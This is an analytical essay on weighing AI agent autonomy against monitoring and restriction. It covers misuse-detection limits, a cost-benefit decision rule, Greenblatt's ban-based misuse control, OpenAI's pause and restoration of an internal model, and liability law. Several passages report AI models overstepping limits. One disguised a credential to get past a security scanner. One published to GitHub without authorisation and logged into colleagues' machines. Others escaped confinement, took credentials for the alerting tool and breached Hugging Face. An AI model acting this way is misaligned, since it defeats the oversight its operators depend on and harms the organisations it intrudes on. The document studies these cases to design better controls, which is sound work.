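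Published cases probably overrepresent careless offenders, because the people best at avoiding detection would not appear in them. One Chinese user gave ChatGPT status reports to edit. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes influence accounts that asked for help with work reports, which revealed their own security concerns. Anthropic found Iranian propagandists who hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of his own server. Anthropic observes in its discussion of biology that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated offender and that more capable ones can hide their intentions.

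The number of published cases can't show what share of misuse a developer catches. A developer that has found 20 campaigns could have caught 90% of about 22 or 10% of 200, and its reports would look the same either way.

An independent list of campaigns would help estimate Anthropic's recall, the share of misuse campaigns it catches. If police and incident-response companies found ten campaigns that had used Claude, without Anthropic's help, and Anthropic had already stopped six of them, its recall would be around 60%, provided that the campaigns outsiders find are as easy for it to detect as the rest. The two tips about influence operations would count as misses, but Anthropic doesn't say how many tips concerned accounts it had already banned, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from them.

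News coverage adds little confirmation. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* gives the same three-hour and 34-hour timings, but takes them from Anthropic. Anthropic's account of GTG-20006 has better support, because Microsoft had separately described the actor's attacks on hotel guests, and earlier public reporting had linked it to a known Russian group, Midnight Blizzard. This makes it more likely that the operation was real and that Anthropic identified it correctly, but does not confirm how quickly Anthropic acted.

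Even selected cases can show that something is possible. One breach shows that agents can do nearly all of the work in a large data theft, and one stolen key shows that a thief can go unstopped for three weeks. A developer choosing between monitoring and restriction also needs to know how often these things happen, which selected cases don't show.

### The missing Fable and Mythos cases

Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report, a case of distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos models. Those models' stronger safeguards may explain this, and there is some direct evidence that they do. The safeguards led Zhipu, the Chinese developer in the distillation case, to give up on Fable. The bird flu researcher also ended up using weaker models because of classifiers.

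But both of those people wanted help with subjects the safeguards cover, cybersecurity and biology. The September report also describes no use of Fable in influence operations, surveillance projects or dating fraud. Blocks on hacking or virus research would hardly have stopped someone from using Fable to write fake news, so the absence of those cases needs another explanation.

The simplest explanation is that Fable was new. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so it was available for less than a third of the period the cases cover, December 2025 to August 2026. The hacktivist's campaign took place in the spring and Anthropic observed the dating-app network in April, so neither could have used Fable 5 then.

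The absence of Fable cases proves little about cybercrime, as a rough calculation shows. Anthropic's chapter on cyber operations covers six groups. If their campaigns had been spread evenly over the nine months, about two would have come after Fable's release. If one offender in three had then chosen Fable, the expected number of Fable cases would be about 0.6, and the chance of seeing none would be a little over half, even if the safeguards had no effect. The real chance may be higher, since Anthropic needs time to find and investigate a campaign, and one that began in August might not have been ready for a report in September.

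Restricted access better explains the lack of Mythos cases, because Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected organisations. Criminals wanted such models. The intruder who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased version of Claude and failed. Restricting access seems to have worked in that case. Restricted access can't explain the lack of Fable cases, because Fable was open to the public.

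The remaining possibility is that people misused these models and Anthropic missed it. Anthropic requires data from Fable and Mythos to be kept for at least 30 days, which should make misuse easier to find than on models where customers can have zero retention. But keeping data longer does not help if nothing in it is flagged, and the most capable models would attract the offenders who are best at avoiding detection.

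Fable probably has a clean record in large part because it has been available only briefly, and Mythos because few people have access to it. The safeguards probably also helped somewhat in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic could test this by publishing the rate of attempted misuse for each model, including blocked attempts, over the same period and for similar customers. If many people tried to misuse Fable and few succeeded, the safeguards would explain its clean record, but if hardly anyone tried, the safeguards would have barely been tested.

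## When monitoring justifies granting more autonomy

A developer has to decide how much an agent may do unattended long before knowing how often people will try to misuse it, but the developer can work out what the decision depends on. For a given kind of task, such as running exploit tests against a server, the developer can either let the agent do it under a monitor or restrict the task and accept that some misuse will still get through.

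### The decision rule

Seven quantities matter, each an average for one task:

- p is the chance that the task is malicious.
- H is the harm a malicious task does if nobody stops it.
- d is the chance of a timely stop, meaning one that comes before the harm is complete.
- r is the share of the harm already done when a timely stop comes.
- s is the share of the harm that gets past the restriction.
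- V is the value the restriction would destroy for legitimate users.
- C is the cost of monitoring and false alarms.

Under a monitor, a malicious task does a harm of rH with probability d and the full H otherwise, which averages H(1 − d(1 − r)). Under the restriction it averages sH. Monitored autonomy is therefore worth granting when

V > pH[(1 − d(1 − r)) − s] + C

Suppose that one task in 100,000 is malicious and that the monitor has a 50% chance of stopping it in time, with a fifth of the harm happening before a timely stop. The monitor then lets through 60% of the harm. If the restriction lets through 10%, the difference is 50 percentage points. The threshold before adding C is therefore $5 a task if H is $1 million, and $50,000 a task if H is $10 billion.

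| Change to the example | Threshold if H is $1 million | Threshold if H is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | $50,000 |
| Chance of a timely stop rises to 0.9 | $1.80 | $18,000 |
| Harm before the stop falls to 5% | $4.25 | $42,500 |
| Half of the harm gets past the restriction | $1 | $10,000 |
| One task in 10 million is malicious | $0.05 | $500 |

In this example, the developer gains more by catching more misuse in time than by stopping caught misuse sooner. It gains most by admitting fewer criminals, which is the purpose of verified access. Restricting autonomy would prevent no more harm than monitoring does if 60% or more of the harm still occurred under the restriction, perhaps because offenders switched to another model.

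V is the value lost through the restriction, which can be much less than the value of the task. If an engineer who costs $60 an hour needs a minute to approve the deletion of a database, the restriction costs $1, however important the deletion is. Under a flat ban on exploit tests, a security firm could lose the whole contract. Developers can therefore justify requiring a quick approval at a level of risk too low to justify a ban.

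To illustrate C, suppose a task uses $5 of computation and monitoring adds 20%, the share OpenAI estimates for its internal system. Monitoring then adds $1 per task. If one legitimate task in 100 also triggers a false alarm that costs the user $30, false alarms add an average of $0.30 per task. C is therefore $1.30, and the lower threshold rises from $5 to $6.30.

The rule compares a monitor with a restriction alone, but most developers use both. If the monitor caught the same share of the misuse that got past the restriction, only 6% of the harm would remain, and the threshold would be $5.40. The monitoring cost would largely cancel out, because the developer would pay it either way.

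### How far to trust the numbers

All these inputs are assumptions, though a d of 0.5 is plausible. In the earlier example of a review queue, reviewers acted correctly on about 61 of 100 malicious sessions. If four fifths of those actions came in time, d would be about 0.49. A developer that used only the monitor's recall for d would get a much higher figure and grant too much autonomy.

An s of 0.1 is close to the 8.5% of jailbreak requests that GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse in OpenAI's tests, but that figure is a share of requests, and the requests that succeed may do more harm than average. Granting autonomy can also change p, because more criminals will sign up if they hear that an agent will now do break-in work.

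Expected values are a reasonable guide to losses that recur often enough to average out, such as card fraud, but a weak guide to catastrophe. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $10 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $100,000, which a large developer could pay many times over. The $10 billion loss could bankrupt the developer and leave most victims without compensation, and no payment would undo any deaths.

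Rare disasters also become likely over enough tasks. In a million tasks, about ten would be malicious at the assumed rate. If monitoring has a 0.5 chance of stopping each one in time, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. Even a restriction that stopped nine attempts in ten would leave that chance at about 63%. If a single success means catastrophe, neither control is good enough, and the developer has to make attempts much rarer or withhold the capability.

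A developer also cannot measure p precisely enough. To be 95% confident that fewer than one task in 10 million is malicious, it would have to check about 30 million independent tasks and find every one legitimate. Yet lowering p from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million lowers the threshold for the $10 billion case from $50,000 to $500. For harm on this scale, capping the chance that a malicious task succeeds is safer than weighing the expected harm against the benefits in dollars.

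### How OpenAI paused and restored a model

OpenAI had to make such a decision about a model for its own staff. The concern was that the agent would overstep its instructions, so p here would be the chance of that rather than the chance that a user is malicious.

The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods. In spring 2026 the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A limited group of staff then used the model under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not shown. When it met a barrier, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models had given up and returned to the user. One such attempt ended with the unauthorised publication on GitHub described earlier.

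In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved in private submissions. It tried to fetch their solutions from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. It was open with the user about this, and wrote in both its comments and its reasoning that it was working around the scanner.

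OpenAI paused access and made four changes before restoring it:

- It turned the failures it had observed into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, having found that its models forgot them during long runs.
- It added the trajectory monitor described earlier, which can pause a session.
- It gave users a better view of what the agent had done and where the monitor had intervened.

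OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited internal access to the model. When OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, staff had been using the model again for several weeks, and the company had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards too cautious and was still reducing unnecessary interruptions.

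The order of these steps is a good model for other developers. OpenAI gave the agent autonomy where the company could watch the results, withdrew it when the results were bad, and restored it for the same limited group before any wider release. Monitoring during the first trial made the pause possible, since the existing tests had missed these failures.

### What the replay test established

The replay gives good evidence that the new safeguards recognise the kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI already knew about. But OpenAI had used the same failures to design the safeguards, so the replay gives little evidence of how often they would catch a new kind.

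OpenAI also acknowledges that a replayed run may not repeat the original misaligned action, because the model behaves partly at random and the company could not reconstruct every environment perfectly. If the agent behaved well in the replay, the monitor had nothing to catch. OpenAI does not report the number of runs, the recall or the false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot calculate d from the result. It also does not report how quickly the monitor stepped in, which r depends on.

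In one of the misses, the model logged in to other running machines under its user's name and tried and failed to enter machines belonging to other employees. This would be more worrying in a customer's agent, where it could be the start of an intrusion.

The absence of serious incidents in the weeks after the restoration is also weak evidence. If staff had completed 1,000 independent runs without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. OpenAI had also changed the model, the monitor and what users could see all at once, so the result cannot be attributed to the monitor alone.

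OpenAI builds fixed tests from known failures, but its paper *How we measure alignment* describes how well the results carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research question. In one of OpenAI's studies, models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A replay may therefore be more reliable for comparing an old safeguard with a new one than for predicting how often the new one will fail.

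Even an excellent monitor justifies autonomy only where it runs. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour, for example, were not running on the tests where the Hugging Face intrusion began.

### Faster stops and less access

In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described an expanded version of the company's layered internal monitoring. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with this system running, it alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their closed environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was again a test on an incident OpenAI had already studied, and no independent validation had appeared when OpenAI published the result.

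A real case from September is better evidence. During training, a model used a configuration error to reach the live internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI has since introduced a central control system that stops a research task within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. If the reviewer had had this system and decided to intervene immediately, the agent would have stopped after about 19 minutes. An agent stealing data at a steady rate over three hours would have taken about a tenth of it by then, so r would be about 0.1.

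The control system also fails safely. The software that runs a model requires authorization from the control system before producing any output, and if the control system breaks down, all requests are blocked until it works again. A monitor gives much weaker grounds for autonomy if the agent can keep running when the monitor fails, especially if the agent can interfere with the monitor.

OpenAI is also trying to measure what its first stage, the activation probes, misses. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company sends a random 5% of the activity the probes clear to the next stage. The most sensitive internal work skips the probes and goes to a reviewing model, which checks it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Until then, an agent that works for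 hours in a single turn may finish something harmful before the reviewing model checks it.

The monitor worked in September, but OpenAI did not rely on it alone. It paused training of its strongest models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The decision rule can explain this, because an untested model with strong hacking skills can do great harm online, while training without a live connection probably loses much less. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out closed environments during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, then protection against misuse and misalignment for customers.

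The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises OpenAI for taking the model offline and reporting what happened, but rejects monitoring as a medium-term or long-term answer to a misaligned model. If a model breaks its limits whenever it can, and later versions get better at it, d falls with every release. Fixing each incident separately would hide the problem without solving it.

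OpenAI partly agrees. It wrote in September that its monitors cannot replace good alignment and that it wants future models never to trigger them. It also reported progress toward that goal. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time, and Astra never did. The objection applies less to criminal customers, because better alignment of the model doesn't change their intentions. But a model that refuses them more reliably would leave less harm for the monitor to catch.

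### Bans where misuse takes many queries

Ryan Greenblatt argues that a developer can prevent catastrophic misuse even if users can jailbreak its models. He wrote most of Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current. His main example is a small group that wants to build a biological weapon but lacks expertise. He assumes that they would need hundreds or thousands of answers from the model, and that the developer needs to recognise only one of their queries to ban them and report them to the police.

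Suppose the group needs 100 queries and the monitor catches each with a probability of only 5%. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Greenblatt would remove dangerous biology from the main model and offer it only in a separate service. Customers would have to submit a passport or similar proof of identity, which makes second accounts harder to open and prosecution easier. The service would cost perhaps five times as much, to pay for the checks. Several different monitors would score each query, and experts would read the most suspicious ones. He would also test the arrangement in advance, requiring that a team of biologists and language model specialists be unable to make about 50 dangerous queries without a very high chance of being caught.

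The decision rule shows why this argument is strong. If an unfinished weapon harms nobody, r is close to zero, and with d at 0.994 only 0.6% of the harm gets past the monitor, compared with the 10% assumed for a restriction. When misuse takes many steps and a person reviews the flags in time, monitoring with bans can be safer than refusals, and it leaves legitimate biologists free to work.

The result depends on the monitors' errors being independent. If one group in ten found a method that the monitors never recognise, the chance of catching a group could not exceed 90%, however many queries it made. Greenblatt hopes that bans would leave attackers too few attempts to find such a method. Even a 99.4% chance of catching each group is not enough against many attackers. With 200 separate groups, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. He therefore proposes that if more than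 three police investigations into attempted weapons are open at once, the developer must shut the service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

Review speed also matters, because an agent can make 100 queries in minutes, while an expert may need a day to open the case. Greenblatt suggests pausing users who have many queries waiting for review, which would turn part of the ban into real-time monitoring. He also concedes that a few very good answers might be enough for some attackers. If each query carries a 5% chance of being caught, a group that needs 30 answers has about a 21% chance of escaping, compared with 95% for a group that needs only one.

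Repeated checks make it more likely that the monitor will catch an attacker, but also that it will wrongly flag an honest customer. In Greenblatt's example, the monitor is allowed to flag 0.1% of legitimate queries. A vaccine researcher who makes 1,000 queries would then have a 63% chance of at least one flag, if the errors are independent. A person reviews each flag before any ban, but if reviewers wrongly confirmed one flag in 100, about ten in every 1,000 such researchers would lose their accounts. These researchers could also be referred to the police under Greenblatt's proposal, and the developer would consider banning their close associates.

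Customers who fear this may choose a competitor with weaker checks, and the careful developer would lose honest users along with dangerous ones. Bans for attempted jailbreaks create a similar risk for security researchers. These costs belong in C. The case still holds for a biology service with few customers, where experts have time to look closely, but the costs matter much more in a service with millions of users.

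For cybercrime, Greenblatt accepts less reliable monitoring. Many people already hack for a living, so he expects a model to add harm mainly by making their work cheaper. If society could tolerate $100 million in damage, he suggests, the developer might only have to keep criminal queries below 100,000, which implies about $1,000 of damage per query. That assumption is outdated. OpenAI reports that Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A few successful runs could each do far more than $1,000 of damage, so the strictness Greenblatt reserves for biology now makes sense for the most dangerous hacking as well.

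### Broad access with oversight

In April 2026 OpenAI argued that limiting strong cybersecurity models to a few approved organisations would leave most defenders exposed, because attackers will not wait and will use whatever tools they can get. Society depends on a much larger group of defenders, including small hospitals, school districts and water utilities. Many of them cannot run such models themselves, so OpenAI proposes to reach them through security companies and other trusted intermediaries.

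OpenAI holds that more powerful or permissive capabilities should come with stronger vetting, security commitments and monitoring. It also wants to be able to tighten limits after release, because fixed safeguards cannot keep up with attackers who change their methods.

This argument changes two terms in the decision rule. The first, V, usually means lost convenience or income, but when the restriction affects defenders, V includes the attacks they would have prevented. If blocking a task leaves a hospital's network open to ransomware, the restriction causes the same kind of harm it is meant to prevent. The second term, s, is high if attackers can get similar help elsewhere. Either change can justify access even when the monitor is mediocre.

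The argument is convincing for work such as finding and repairing flaws in one's own software. It is weaker for attack tools, because a defender may need months to install a repair, while an intruder can use a flaw on the day the agent finds it. OpenAI also profits from broad access. It later acted more cautiously than its April language might suggest, initially reserving Astra's advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. This is consistent with its principle, but it means that even a developer that favours broad access restricts access to its strongest capabilities.

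### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take a stricter position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argue that nobody should build "fully autonomous" systems, which they define as systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. They rank systems by how much the model controls, from programs in which the model's output doesn't affect the next step, up to agents that write and execute new code. The four researchers worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year.

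Mitchell and colleagues argue that people give up a little more control at each level of autonomy, and that the risks to people grow as they do. At the lower levels, a developer controls the code an agent can use and can block it from, for example, communicating with outsiders. An agent that creates its own code can cause security breaches the developer did not foresee, and it might build a process that overrides a safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues find many foreseeable harms in full autonomy and no clear benefit, so they prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

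This challenges the decision rule, which treats d as a property of the monitor. If the agent can disable the monitor, d also depends on the agent and may fall to zero in the runs that matter most. The Hugging Face intrusion supports the concern, since the agents obtained credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example supports human control over rare and grave decisions, which get people's full attention. It is less relevant to routine approvals, where Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

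"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed," by Mitchell and colleagues, rules out less than its title suggests. Coding agents in 2026 routinely write and run new code, but an agent that does so in a closed environment, with limits it cannot change, still works within predefined constraints. The disproof of the Erdős conjecture shows a benefit of letting a model work alone for a long time, but not of letting it escape its limits. A developer could accept the paper's argument and still allow very long runs, provided the agent cannot control its confinement or the means of stopping it.

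The paper gives less help with criminal customers, because it deals mainly with harm from errors, misplaced trust and hijacked agents.

### Rules in advance and liability afterwards

Economists have studied a similar choice in accident law, where governments can set safety rules in advance or let people act and make them pay for the harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1983) names four factors that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

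*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) puts the first three into mathematics. A regulator that cannot tell parties apart has to set one standard, suited to the average risk. It demands too much care from the safest parties and too little from the most dangerous. Under liability, each party adjusts its care to its own risk, but only as far as it expects to pay. If it causes harm h, has assets y and faces a lawsuit with probability q, its expected payment is

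q × min(h, y)

Suppose a careless agent causes $1 million of damage. A bank with far more than that in assets and a 90% chance of being sued expects to pay $900,000, so it has good reason to supervise its agents. An anonymous user with $50,000 in assets and a 10% chance of being sued expects to pay $5,000, or 0.5% of the harm.

Restricting agents resembles regulation set in advance, while bans, lawsuits and prosecutions resemble liability. A flat ban on exploit tests has the same defect as Shavell's uniform standard, because it burdens a careful security firm as much as a thief. Monitoring makes liability more effective by raising the chance that whoever causes harm is held responsible, but it doesn't increase their assets, and a harm of $10 billion would still exceed what almost any customer could pay.

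*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that society generally gains from using both. Where liability gives people a reasonable incentive to take care, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without liability. If the incentive is too weak, liability adds nothing and the standard can't be lowered. By analogy, the threat of a ban can justify lighter restrictions on an established company, but not on an account that someone can replace for $20.

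The analogy is limited because the parties in Shavell's model cause harm by accident and weigh the cost of taking care, whereas a thief intends the harm. The model fits a company that supervises its agents badly, or a developer that monitors them badly, better than it fits a criminal. It likely overstates the incentive to avoid harm when misuse is deliberate.

### Matching actions to controls

A developer can apply the decision rule separately to each type of action, so one agent may have more autonomy for some actions than for others within the same task. The table gives a starting point for ordinary customers, assuming that the developer can see the actions and that reviewers respond in time. Where the table lists approval, it should come from the account's owner through a separate channel, since someone with a stolen key could otherwise approve their own requests.

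| Action | Main control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Editing files under version control | Later review | Someone can restore the old version |
| Drafting messages or searching public information | Later review across sessions | One result rarely does much harm, and misuse shows in the pattern |
| Reading confidential files or stored passwords | Real-time monitoring | Nobody can undo a disclosure, but the search for the files may give a warning |
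| Sending a large archive to a new address | Real-time monitoring, with a check before sending | A single call can complete a theft |
| Making a payment | Real-time monitoring for small sums, restriction by approval for large ones | The bank may be able to recall the money, but only for a while |
| Deleting a live database or its backups | Restriction by approval | Approval takes a minute, and the loss may be permanent |
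| Testing break-ins on other organisations' systems | Restriction to verified users, with real-time monitoring | Authorised tests and intrusions look alike |
| Giving detailed help with dangerous viruses | Restriction to verified users, with real-time monitoring and expert review | One missed case could be a catastrophe |
| Changing the agent's own monitor or confinement | Restriction for everyone | The other controls depend on it |
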